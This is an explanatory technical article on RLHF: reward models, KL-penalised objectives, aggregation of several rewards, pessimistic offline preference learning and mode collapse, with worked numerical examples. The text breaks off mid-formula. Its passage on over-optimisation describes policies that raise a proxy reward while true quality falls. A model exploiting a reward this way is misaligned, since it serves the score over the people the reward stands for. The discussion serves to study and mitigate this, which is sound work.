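# Optimising a policy against an aggregated reward model: reference distributions, KL regularisation and over-optimisation

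## What are an aggregated reward model and a KL-regularised objective?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, so it tends to reproduce the patterns in that writing, including harmful ones. In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices by giving each response a numerical score, and developers adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Developers often have several scores for each response because they use several scoring models, criteria or groups of people. They combine these scores into one number, the aggregated reward. This number measures what people want only imperfectly, so developers commonly add a penalty for moving far from the model they started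 with. The penalty is a multiple of a quantity called the KL divergence, and an objective that contains it is KL-regularised.

### From comparisons to a policy

A prompt, x, is the text a user gives the model, and a response, y, is the text the model returns. The model generates a response one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and the tokens so far. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 has probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. In reinforcement learning, the study of learning from rewards, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a policy whose actions are tokens. For most of what follows, the individual tokens do not matter, and the policy, π, is a distribution over whole responses, where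 π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x.

A reward model is a function r(x, y) that gives a response a score. It is usually a language model too, with a final layer that outputs a single number. People tend to be inconsistent when they assign scores directly, so developers mostly ask them which of two responses is better, and connect the answers to scores through the Bradley–Terry model:

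P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?", response A is a full explanation with reward 2, and response B is a vague sentence with reward 1. The model predicts that people choose A with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because the formula uses only the difference between the rewards. Comparisons therefore contain no information about the absolute level of a reward.

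Developers start from a pre-trained model, usually after fine-tuning it on example answers, and sample two or more responses to each of many prompts. People mark the response they prefer. The developers then fit the reward model by minimising the average of −log P over the recorded choices. In the example, a person who picks A adds −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31 to this loss, and a person who picks B adds −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31. After that the reward model stays fixed. The policy generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The usual algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which makes many small updates. No person judges these later responses, which makes the method affordable but means that the reward model's mistakes can go uncorrected.

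### The objective and its penalty

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here the two distributions are the policy and the reference policy, π_ref, a fixed model that is usually the one training starts from:

KL(π, π_ref) = E_π[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)].

E_π is the average over responses drawn from π. Suppose A and B are the only possible responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and training has moved the policy to 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Swapping the distributions changes the value, here to 0.22, so the divergence is not a true distance. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the direction in this formula gives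 a large penalty when the policy puts substantial probability on responses to which the reference policy gives very little.

The standard objective is the policy's expected reward minus β times this divergence, averaged over prompts:

J(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref).

With β = 0.5 and rewards of 2 and 1, the reference policy scores 1.5. The policy that gives A a probability of 0.8 scores 1.8 − 0.10 = 1.70. Always answering A has the highest expected reward, 2, but its divergence from the reference is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so it scores only 1.65. A smaller β penalises divergence less, which lets the policy move further from the reference. At β = 0.1, always answering A scores 1.93 and the 0.8 policy scores 1.78. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1, which at β = 0.5 gives A a probability of about 0.88.

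In practice, developers subtract the penalty from each response's reward, so the reward becomes r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) uses this method. In the example, A's reward drops from 2 to about 1.77, while B's rises from 1 to about 1.46 because the policy now produces B less often than the reference policy would. A single response can therefore receive a bonus, although the average penalty is never negative. Weighting the two adjusted rewards by 0.8 and 0.2 again gives 1.70.

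The proxy reward is the score that training optimises, and the true reward is the quality that this score should measure. Over-optimisation is further optimisation that raises the proxy reward while the true reward stalls or falls. Experimenters usually detect it by using a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. In extreme cases it is visible in the model's output, and Lambert lists repeated text, sudden changes of language and strings of special characters as signs.

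The KL penalty is less widely used than it was. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 still use a KL term against a reference policy, but in his lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* he describes it as disappearing from recipes for models that use tools over many steps. GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 omit it. The change goes with a shift in the source of reward. Many of these systems learn from verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer is right, and Lambert judges such rewards much less prone to over-optimisation than learned reward models. When his team trained an agent to work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the team settled on β = 0. The objective above remains the normal one where the reward is a learned model of human preference, and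 most of the theory about it applies to that case.

### What gets aggregated

An aggregated reward is one score computed from several. The most common rule is a weighted sum, w_1·r_1 + … + w_K·r_K. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, component rewards of 2 and 1 give 1.7. Xiao and Zhu use this formula both for reward models trained on different subsets of one dataset, which all estimate the same quantity, and for a pair of models that measure different qualities, factual accuracy and completeness.

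An ensemble consists of several estimates of one quantity. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical comparisons with identical settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the scoring layer's starting values and the order of the data. Suppose the five models score a response at 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 4.4. Their mean is 2.5, pulled up by the one high score. Taking the minimum, which the paper calls worst-case optimisation, gives 1.8. A third rule subtracts a multiple λ of the variance from the mean; the variance here is 0.92, so λ = 0.5 gives 2.04. All three rules depend on there being a right answer that the members approximate. If two members score the same response at 2 and −1, at least one is wrong by 1.5 or more, whatever the true reward is. Disagreement within an ensemble is therefore noise, and averaging reduces it to the extent that the members err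 independently. Members that learned from the same comparisons may also share mistakes, which averaging does not remove.

Scores for different qualities behave differently. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a paper on training without a single correct answer to check against, gives each prompt a list of weighted criteria. A language model judges whether the response meets each criterion, and the yes-or-no verdicts are combined into a normalised reward. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, a response that meets the criteria with weights 3 and 1 gets 4/6 ≈ 0.67. The unmet criterion does not show that the other two verdicts were wrong, since a response can be accurate but incomplete. The weights express how much of one quality is worth giving up for another, which more data on accuracy can't determine. In a variant, the judging model receives the whole list and returns one overall score, so nobody sets the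 exact trade-off by hand.

Different people's rewards can also conflict without any of them being wrong. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, estimate a separate reward function from each person's comparisons, then merge the functions using rules from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. Suppose one user wants short answers and scores a short response at 2 and a long one at −1, while another wants detail and scores them at −1 and 2. Both responses average 0.5, which describes someone indifferent to length, although neither user is. Inside an ensemble, scores of 2 and −1 for the same response proved an error, but here both can be correct.

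In the last two cases, each component is still an estimate and may be wrong about the quality or person it represents, but disagreement between components is not evidence that any of them is wrong.

A developer cannot always tell from the data which case they face. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement among human annotators at 60 to 75 per cent, and they imitated the disagreement by flipping a quarter of the labels in their synthetic dataset, which treats it as noise. Whether that is right depends on why the developer consults annotators, a question that *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) addresses. If annotators extend the designers' judgment to new cases, dissent is noise around the designers' view. If they supply evidence about a fact, a majority vote may be a sound way to find it. If they supply evidence about what a community thinks, the split in opinion is what the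 developer should estimate. If they have authority to decide on behalf of a population, the choice of aggregation rule becomes a question of fairness and legitimacy.

Developers can also aggregate people's preferences before training any reward model. Alignment datasets typically collapse several annotators' votes into one majority label, as *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out. This loses information about how divided the annotators were. If 60 of 100 people prefer A to B, the reward difference that reproduces their votes under the Bradley–Terry model is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The majority label records only that A won, and the reward difference that best fits this label alone is infinite. In practice, only the limits of the model and its training keep the difference finite. A single reward model fitted to such labels is therefore already an aggregate, even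 if its developers never wrote down a weighted sum.

### Two subtractions and three distributions

Some objectives in this literature subtract a further term, which is easy to confuse with the KL penalty. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, score a policy by

E_π[r(x, y)] − E_μref[r(x, y)],

where μ_ref, the reference distribution, is a fixed distribution over responses. (Their own notation covers whole sequences of states and actions, of which a prompt with its response is a special case.) The subtracted term is a baseline: the reward that responses from μ_ref would earn on average. Zhan and colleagues include it because comparisons reveal only differences between rewards.

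The KL penalty averages a log-ratio of probabilities under the policy being trained, while the baseline averages a reward under a fixed distribution. In the running example, if μ_ref gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, the baseline is 1.5. When the policy raises its probability of A from 0.8 to 1, the divergence grows from 0.19 to 0.69 and the baseline stays at 1.5. Adding 100 to both rewards raises the baseline to 101.5 but leaves the divergence unchanged, because the divergence does not depend on the rewards. Only the penalty keeps the policy near a given model. For one fixed reward, subtracting the baseline changes every policy's score by the same amount, so it cannot change which policy is best. The baseline can matter in the algorithm of Zhan and colleagues because they judge each policy by the least favourable of many reward functions that fit the data, and the baseline differs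 between reward functions.

Textbooks also use the word "baseline" for another quantity. Xiao and Zhu subtract a baseline from the rewards during policy updates to make the estimated direction of improvement less noisy, and they set it to the expected reward from the current state onwards. This baseline changes with the policy, unlike the expectation under μ_ref.

The two subtractions use two fixed distributions, π_ref and μ_ref, and the comparisons come from a third, the data distribution. Zhan and colleagues keep these distinct. They draw one response of each pair from a distribution μ_0 and the other from a distribution μ_1. They let μ_ref be any known distribution, but recommend μ_1 and allow the expectation under it to be approximated by an average over the μ_1 responses in the dataset. Park and colleagues follow them in one algorithm, where each person has a reference distribution that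 may be set to μ_1. In another algorithm, which sorts people into clusters, they subtract the expectation under μ_1. Neither procedure needs a reference policy, since neither contains a KL penalty.

The reference policy and the data distribution are often the same. In the experiments of Coste and colleagues, a single fine-tuned model generated the response pairs and also served as the starting point to which the penalty tied the policy. The two distributions differ when a developer trains a new model on comparisons of an older model's responses. The reference policy is then the new model before training, while the data come from the old model. A developer who wants a baseline must still choose whether to compute it under one of these distributions or another one.

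## Why does the objective subtract an expected reward under a reference distribution?

The Bradley–Terry model uses only reward differences, so no number of comparisons can determine the level of a reward. Statisticians call such a quantity non-identifiable. The unknown level can differ between prompts, because annotators normally compare two responses to the same prompt. A score of 4 on one prompt and 1 on another is therefore no evidence that the response with the 4 is better. Enough comparisons can determine the difference between two rewards on the same prompt, because it changes the predicted share of people who prefer the higher-scoring response, which is 0.73 for a difference of 1 and 0.88 for a difference of 2.

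When developers optimise one fixed reward, an unknown constant offset in it does no harm, because it adds the same amount to every policy's score. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, make the same observation about comparisons of whole action sequences.

The clustering algorithm of Park and colleagues optimises one estimated reward function for each cluster of people, so deleting the subtracted term would leave the same policy. Elsewhere they consider many candidate rewards at once. Doing so here would require a separate set of candidates for every possible assignment of people to clusters, because they do not know the assignment for certain. Their guarantee for clustering therefore rests on a stronger assumption, that the data represent every policy well and not only the policy they hope to match.

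### Judging a policy by its worst plausible reward

The subtracted term starts to matter when developers are pessimistic, meaning they judge each policy by the least favourable reward still consistent with the data. They have reason to be pessimistic because a best-fitting reward can be badly wrong about responses that seldom appear in the comparisons. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) constructs a problem with four possible responses in which the policy that maximises the best-fitting reward falls short of the optimum by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. The shortfall of the paper's pessimistic policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

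FREEHAND, the algorithm of Zhan and colleagues, applies pessimism to general reward functions. It first uses maximum likelihood to choose r̂, the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, from a class of candidates such as all the functions that a given neural network can represent. Suppose people compared responses a and b 100 times and chose a 73 times. The best-fitting reward difference is ln(73/27) ≈ 0.99, and the log-likelihood of the data under it is −58.3.

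The algorithm then forms a confidence set of the candidates that fit almost as well as r̂, meaning those whose log-likelihood is at most ζ lower. The developer chooses ζ. With ζ = 3, the set contains the candidates whose reward difference between a and b is between about 0.46 and 1.57. Membership does not depend on the overall level of the rewards or on the score of a response c that nobody compared. Zhan and colleagues choose ζ large enough that the true reward lies in the set with high probability.

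In the last step the algorithm selects the policy

π̂ = argmax_π min_r ( J(π; r) − E_μref[r] ),

where J(π; r) is the expected reward of policy π under r, without a KL penalty, and the minimum runs over the confidence set. For each policy it finds the candidate reward under which the policy gains least over μ_ref, and it picks the policy whose smallest gain is largest.

Zhan and colleagues include the second term because the confidence set measures the uncertainty in the difference between two rewards, but not in a single reward. If the class contained every copy of each candidate shifted by a constant, then without the subtraction every policy's worst-case score would be minus infinity. Zhan and colleagues require rewards to lie between 0 and a maximum, r_max, which rules out infinite values, but the unsubtracted worst case would still depend on which shifts the class happened to include.

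### A worked example

Suppose there are three possible responses, and the data compare only two of them, a and b. The confidence set contains two rewards, r_1 and r_2. Under both, the reward for a is exactly 1 higher than the reward for b, so they fit the data equally well. Let μ_ref be the distribution with probability 1/2 on each of a and b.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| r_1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
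| r_2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Worst case | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| r_1 minus its mean over a and b (0.5) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| r_2 minus its mean over a and b (4.5) | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Worst case after subtraction | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Without the subtraction, c has the highest worst-case reward (3, versus 1 for a), even though nobody has ever compared c with anything. This happens because r_1 is lower than r_2 for every response, so the worst case is always r_1. Under r_2, c is no better than b, but r_2 has no effect on the result.

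The data give no basis for the difference in level between r_1 and r_2. Lowering every reward in r_2 by 4 gives 1, 0 and 0, which predict the same choice for every pair of responses. Without subtracting the expected reference reward, the worst cases become 1, 0 and 0, so response a now wins and the decision is reversed. With the subtraction, r_2 has the values 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5 both before and after the shift, and response a wins either way.

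The subtraction protects a gain over the reference. Whichever reward is true, always answering a beats a random draw from a and b by 0.5, while always answering c could turn out 0.5 worse than that draw. But if r_1 is true, always answering a misses a larger reward, since c is worth 3 and a only 1. A developer who wanted to limit the largest possible shortfall from the best response would prefer c to a, because c can fall short by at most 1 (under r_2) and a by as much as 2 (under r_1). FREEHAND suits developers who consider falling below the present standard worse than missing an improvement.

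Fixing the reward's level by convention still involves choosing a reference. Zhu and colleagues require the reward's parameters to sum to zero. When each response has its own parameter, this amounts to subtracting the mean reward over all responses, including c. If that were the only subtraction in the example, r_1 would become −0.33, −1.33 and 1.67, and r_2 would become 0.67, −0.33 and −0.33. The policy with the best worst case would then answer c a third of the time and a otherwise. If the reference always answers c, the best policy does too, because every other policy might do worse. A reference that puts weight on responses outside the data, such as c, can therefore lead the policy to choose them.

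### Coverage and the guarantee

How close π̂ comes to a better policy depends on coverage, which is how well the data represent the responses that the better policy produces. Let π_tar be a target policy that the developer hopes to match, r* the true reward, and e(y) = r*(y) − r(y) the error of a candidate r on response y. Zhan and colleagues define the concentrability coefficient, C, as the largest value over all candidates of

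( E_πtar[e(y)] − E_μref[e(y)] ) / √( E[(e(y_0) − e(y_1))²] ),

or zero if that value is negative. In the denominator, y_0 comes from μ_0 and y_1 from μ_1, the distributions that supplied the compared responses. The numerator is the amount by which r understates the target's gain over the reference, and the denominator is the typical size of r's error on the pairs in the data. A large coefficient means that a reward can be almost right about the data and still very wrong about the target.

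In the example, suppose r_1 is the true reward. The errors of r_2 are then −4, −4 and −1. r_2 understates the gain from always answering c by −1 − (−4) = 3, but its error on the difference between a and b is zero. The coefficient for c is therefore infinite, so no number of comparisons between a and b would ensure that the algorithm matches c. If a is the target, the numerator is zero because both rewards give a the same gain.

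With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy that FREEHAND returns satisfies

J(π_tar; r*) − J(π̂; r*) ≤ √( constant × C² κ² log(𝒩/δ) / N ).

N is the number of comparisons, and halving the bound takes four times as many. 𝒩 measures the size of the class of candidate rewards; for a linear reward with d parameters, log 𝒩 grows roughly in proportion to d. κ is one over the smallest slope of the sigmoid across the possible reward differences. It is about 5 if differences stay within 1 and about 150 if they can reach 5. It grows because people choose almost unanimously when the difference is large, which makes the exact size of the difference hard to estimate from their choices. The theorem assumes that the class contains the true reward and that people choose as the preference model predicts. Either assumption may not hold for a neural network trained on the judgments of many annotators.

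When the target is μ_ref itself, the numerator of the coefficient is zero for every candidate, and the bound becomes J(π̂; r*) ≥ E_μref[r*]. This holds because a policy that copies μ_ref gains zero under every reward, so the policy with the largest worst-case gain must gain at least zero in the worst case. If the true reward is in the confidence set, that policy's true gain is at least its worst-case gain. Zhan and colleagues therefore advise setting μ_ref to μ_1 or μ_0, which ensures that the trained policy does at least as well as the responses in the data. Replacing the exact expectation under μ_1 with an average over the dataset adds an error of order √(log(1/δ)/N).

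The guarantee is a lower bound, and whether the policy does much better than that depends on C. With μ_ref = μ_1, C is at most the square root of the largest ratio between a response's probability under the target and its probability under μ_0. If c made up a tenth of the responses from μ_0, a target policy that always answers c would have a ratio of 10, and C would be at most 3.2. For long responses the ratio can be very large. If the target makes each token of a 100-token response 1.1 times as likely as μ_0 does, the ratio is 1.1^100, or about 13,800. Zhan and colleagues prove that good coverage at each step is not enough in general, even if the reward is a sum of per-step rewards.

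Ren and Xie show that step-by-step coverage suffices under different conditions. They too assume that the reward is a sum over steps, but they draw both sequences in each comparison from the same distribution, whereas the negative result of Zhan and colleagues allows μ_0 and μ_1 to differ and measures coverage only by μ_0. The leading term in the number of comparisons Ren and Xie require grows with the fourth power of the number of steps. Their result helps little for a language model whose state is all the text so far, because by the last token the state and the action together make up the whole response, so the ratio for that step equals the ratio for the whole response.

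A further obstacle is computation. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the last step of FREEHAND is hard to carry out in general, and they suggest replacing the confidence set with a penalty for poor fit. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, take this route for language models and add a KL penalty:

max_π min_r { η · ( E_π[r] − E_μref[r] − β · KL(π, π_ref) ) + L(r) }.

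L(r) is the average loss of r on the comparisons, and η sets the weight of pessimism relative to fit. Liu and colleagues require only that the data cover μ_ref. In their experiments they use the preferred responses as the reference, which turns the subtracted term into a supervised fine-tuning loss. In the three-response example, this reference would choose *a* 73 per cent of the time. Because this reference is better, the guaranteed gain of *a* falls from 0.5 to 0.27, but it is still the largest of the three.

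### Similar subtractions with other purposes

Zhu and colleagues subtract a reference vector v, whereas Zhan and colleagues subtract an expectation. Zhu and colleagues use a linear reward, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a known list of features and θ is a list of weights to learn. They score a policy by its estimated reward minus a penalty for uncertainty, and they subtract v from the policy's average features in both the reward estimate and the penalty. In their example, response a has features (1, 1) and response b has features (1, 0). The difference is (0, 1), so comparing them gives information about the second weight but not the first, which adds the same amount to both rewards. With v = 0, the uncertainty assigned to a grows without limit as λ, a small stabilising constant, goes to zero. With v equal to the features of b, that uncertainty never exceeds 1. As a rule of thumb,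 Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

They also remark that subtracting a constant vector v does not change the resulting policy. That is true for any fixed θ, but v also enters the penalty, so it can change the policy that their algorithm selects. Suppose a's estimated advantage over b is 0.5, λ is 0.01, and the multiplier on the uncertainty is 1. With v = 0, the penalties are 10.05 for a and 10.00 for b, so a scores 0.45 higher and is selected. With b as the reference, b scores 0 and a's penalty is 0.995, which gives a a score of 0.5 − 0.995 ≈ −0.5. The algorithm then selects b because a's estimated advantage is smaller than its uncertainty.

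A worst-case objective can also include a reference term when the level of the reward is known. In *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022) study data that record the rewards themselves, so there is no unknown constant to cancel. They subtract the value of the behaviour policy, which collected the data, because the strength of the pessimism is hard to tune without trying policies out. Maximising the worst-case gain over the behaviour policy produces a policy that is no worse at any strength, provided that the class of value functions is rich enough and the behaviour policy is among the candidates. Pessimism about the policy's value alone guarantees this only for well-chosen strengths. On one simulated control task, their method beat the behaviour policy at strengths from 0.01 to 10, while pessimism about the value alone did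 so only in a narrow range of strengths.

Zhan and colleagues call the similarity between their algorithm and that of Cheng and colleagues superficial, because the motives differ. But the guarantees are closely related, since both follow from the fact that a policy can copy the reference and gain exactly zero. For a developer who learns from comparisons, subtracting the expected reward under the reference therefore cancels the reward's level and also gives the protection that Cheng and colleagues wanted.

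The baseline that PPO and other policy-gradient methods subtract during updates reduces noise without changing the objective. These methods estimate the direction of improvement from sampled responses by multiplying each response's reward by the gradient of its log-probability. Suppose a policy answers a or b with equal probability and has one parameter, the log-odds of a. The gradients are 0.5 for a and −0.5 for b. If the rewards are 5 for a and 4 for b, sampling a gives an estimate of 2.5 and sampling b gives −2, which average 0.25. Subtracting 4.5 from both rewards makes both estimates 0.25, which removes the noise and keeps the average the same. Subtracting any number that does not depend on the sampled response preserves the average, because the gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero under the policy.

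With several people, there are several unknown levels. Park and colleagues give each person i a reward r_i, built from features of a response that everyone shares and weights that belong to that person. A collection of candidate rewards enters their confidence set if, for every person, its reward differences on the compared pairs stay close to the best-fitting ones. The policy for person i then maximises

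min_r ( J(π; r_i) − E_μ(i,ref)[r_i] ),

where μ(i,ref) is that person's own reference distribution. The result is a separate policy for each person, and no one's unknown level affects it. One part of the error bound shrinks with the total number of comparisons, since everybody's data help to estimate the shared features, and another part shrinks only with the number that each person supplies. When Park and colleagues train a single policy for everyone, they subtract the expected value of the aggregated reward, which is not the same as centring each person's reward before combining them.

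## Which policy does the KL-regularised objective select?

For one fixed reward, the best policy depends only on the reward, the reference policy and β, and a short calculation gives it exactly. Fix a prompt x and define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

Z(x), the partition function, is the average of e^(r/β) over responses from the reference policy. Dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

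r(x, y) = β log Z(x) + β log π*(y|x) − β log π_ref(y|x).

Substituting this expression for the reward in J(π) = E_π[r] − β · KL(π, π_ref) cancels the π_ref terms and leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π, π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second term is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum and its score is β log Z. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes this proof and notes that the same mathematics underlies variational inference, a standard way of approximating probability distributions.

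In the running example, with rewards of 2 and 1, equal reference probabilities and β = 0.5, Z is about 31.0 and the best possible score is 0.5 × ln 31.0 ≈ 1.717. The policy that answers A with probability 0.8 scored 1.704, which is 0.013 lower. This difference is β times the policy's divergence from π*, which gives A a probability of 0.88. The best score always lies between the reference policy's average reward (1.5 in this example) and the highest reward (2). It approaches the average as β grows and the highest reward as β shrinks.

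Nobody can compute Z exactly for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible response. PPO does not need Z, because a constant does not affect which changes to the policy are improvements. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) explains that other methods fit the policy directly to the formula for π*. DPO (direct preference optimisation) compares two responses to the same prompt, so Z cancels. A\*PO uses single responses and estimates Z from samples of the reference policy.

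### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule. It multiplies π_ref, which acts as the prior, by e^(r/β), which acts as the likelihood, and rescales the result. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, make this correspondence exact for rewards that are never positive, since e^r is then a valid probability. In their example, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, π* is then the reference model's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive.

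Suppose the reference policy gives each of two responses a probability of 0.5, and a reader would find the first inoffensive with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.3. At β = 1, the first response's probability rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75, and Z = 0.6 is the overall chance that a response is inoffensive. Setting β to 0.5 squares the likelihoods and raises the first response's probability to 0.9, which is the posterior after two independent readers have both found the response inoffensive. A smaller β therefore makes the reward count as stronger evidence.

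A reward fitted to pairwise comparisons is not the log-probability of any such event, so for most RLHF the equivalence is only formal. It is still useful for distinguishing between choosing a reward whose π* is not what developers want and approximating π* badly in training. It also shows that developers can sample from π* exactly without training, by drawing responses from the reference policy and keeping each with probability e^((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward.

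### What changes the optimum and what does not

A response that the reference policy never produces has probability zero under π* too, whatever its reward. Language models normally give every string of tokens some positive probability, so in practice a rare response can become likely under π*, but only if its reward is high enough. If one response is a million times rarer than another under the reference policy, its reward must be higher by β × ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8β for π* to make them equally likely.

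Adding a constant to every reward multiplies e^(r/β) and Z by the same factor, so it leaves the optimum unchanged, as it does in the objective without a penalty. The constant can differ between prompts because each prompt has its own Z.

The scale of the reward does affect the optimum. Only the ratio r/β enters the formula, so multiplying the reward by k has the same effect on π* as dividing β by k. A value of β therefore means little unless the scale of the reward is also known. Some algorithms change that scale from prompt to prompt. GRPO, a common alternative to PPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt and divides their rewards by the group's standard deviation. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a group of eight, the standard deviation is 0.33 if one response is correct and 0.5 if four are. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Jia,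 Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, at β = 0.001, this division turns a reward gap of 1 into an r/β gap of 3,024 in the first case and 2,000 in the second.

Expected reward rises as β falls, and the rate has a simple form. Let t = 1/β. Differentiating the formula for π* gives

dπ*(y)/dt = π*(y) · (r(y) − E_π*[r]),

so responses with above-average rewards gain probability. Multiplying by r(y) and summing over responses gives

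dE_π*[r]/dt = E_π*[r²] − (E_π*[r])² = Var_π*(r).

The expected reward thus rises with t at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under π*, and stops rising only when all responses that π* produces have the same reward. In the running example the variance is 0.88 × 0.12 ≈ 0.105, so increasing t from 2 to 2.1 should add about 0.0105. The exact gain is 0.0101. The true reward may fall while this proxy reward rises.

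The divergence KL(π*, π_ref) rises with t at a rate of t times the same variance. If the rewards of the reference policy's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the optimum at β gains s²/β in expected reward at a divergence of s²/(2β²), so the gain is s√(2·KL). Korbak and colleagues note that their Bayesian account had yet to explain a similar pattern in RLHF training, where expected reward is roughly linear in √KL. The calculation reproduces this pattern across the optima as β falls, but a training run at a fixed β need not pass through those optima.

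### A worked binary case

Suppose a response is either correct, with reward 1, or incorrect, with reward 0, and the reference policy is correct with probability 0.01. The formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into odds of about 222 to 1.

| β | Probability of a correct answer under π* | KL(π*, π_ref) in nats |
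|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.069 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.600 | 2.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.996 | 4.56 |
| 0.05 | 1.000 | 4.61 |

Most of the change happens between β = 0.5 and β = 0.1, because the variance of a binary reward is largest when the two outcomes are equally likely. Below 0.1, almost nothing changes. A policy that gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as the reference policy, has a divergence of ln 100 ≈ 4.61 from it, and the divergence of π* never exceeds this value. Sampling from the reference policy and discarding incorrect answers would give nearly the same distribution as π* with β below 0.1, but would take about 100 draws for each response kept.

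The same β has a very different effect on a harder prompt. If the reference policy is correct once in a million attempts, π* at β = 0.1 is correct only about 2 per cent of the time.

### When the optimum concentrates on a few responses

Without a KL penalty, an optimal policy gives only the responses with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues point out that this happens even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, and they credit the penalty with preserving the variety of the original model. How much variety survives depends on the ratio between two responses, in which Z cancels:

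π*(y_1)/π*(y_2) = [π_ref(y_1)/π_ref(y_2)] · e^((r(y_1) − r(y_2))/β).

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to argue that, at common settings, the optimal policy itself has little variety. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1, at β = 0.001 the optimal policy makes the higher-scoring one e^100 (more than 10^43) times as likely as the other. A learned reward model almost never gives two good responses exactly the same score, so with a small β the optimal policy strongly favours one of them because of a trivial difference in score.

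*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents collapse. It proves that every response keeps a positive probability if the reference policy gives it one. The proof is correct, but a positive probability can be as small as 10^−43, in which case no user will ever see the response. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the expected-reward term pushes the policy to concentrate its probability and that the KL penalty only counteracts this push, so the outcome depends on how carefully developers tune β.

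When two responses have equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1 and they keep their reference ratio at every β. If the reference policy gives one correct proof 99 times as often as another, so does π*. Lowering β removes incorrect proofs but leaves this ratio unchanged. When the less likely response has the higher reward, which one π* favours depends on β. GX-Chen and colleagues built a small example with rewards of 0.75 and 1 and reference log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95, respectively. The two responses should be equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.132, and the trained policy switched its preference between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

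The ratio can also be used to preserve variety. GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards so that the optimal policy makes all responses above a reward threshold equally likely. The anchor is the one of these that is most likely under the reference policy. Each response above the threshold gets the anchor's reward plus β times the logarithm of how many times rarer it is than the anchor. At β = 0.1, a response 100 times rarer gets a bonus of 0.46.

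Matrenok and colleagues study a related effect across prompts. They use the word "sharpening" for training that concentrates probability on solutions the model already finds easily, which improves its first attempt but often reduces the range of problems it can solve in many attempts. One remedy is to reward pass@k, the probability that at least one of k responses is correct. They show that the optimum has the same exponential form as before, but with β replaced by

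β_eff = β / (k · (1 − p*)^(k−1)),

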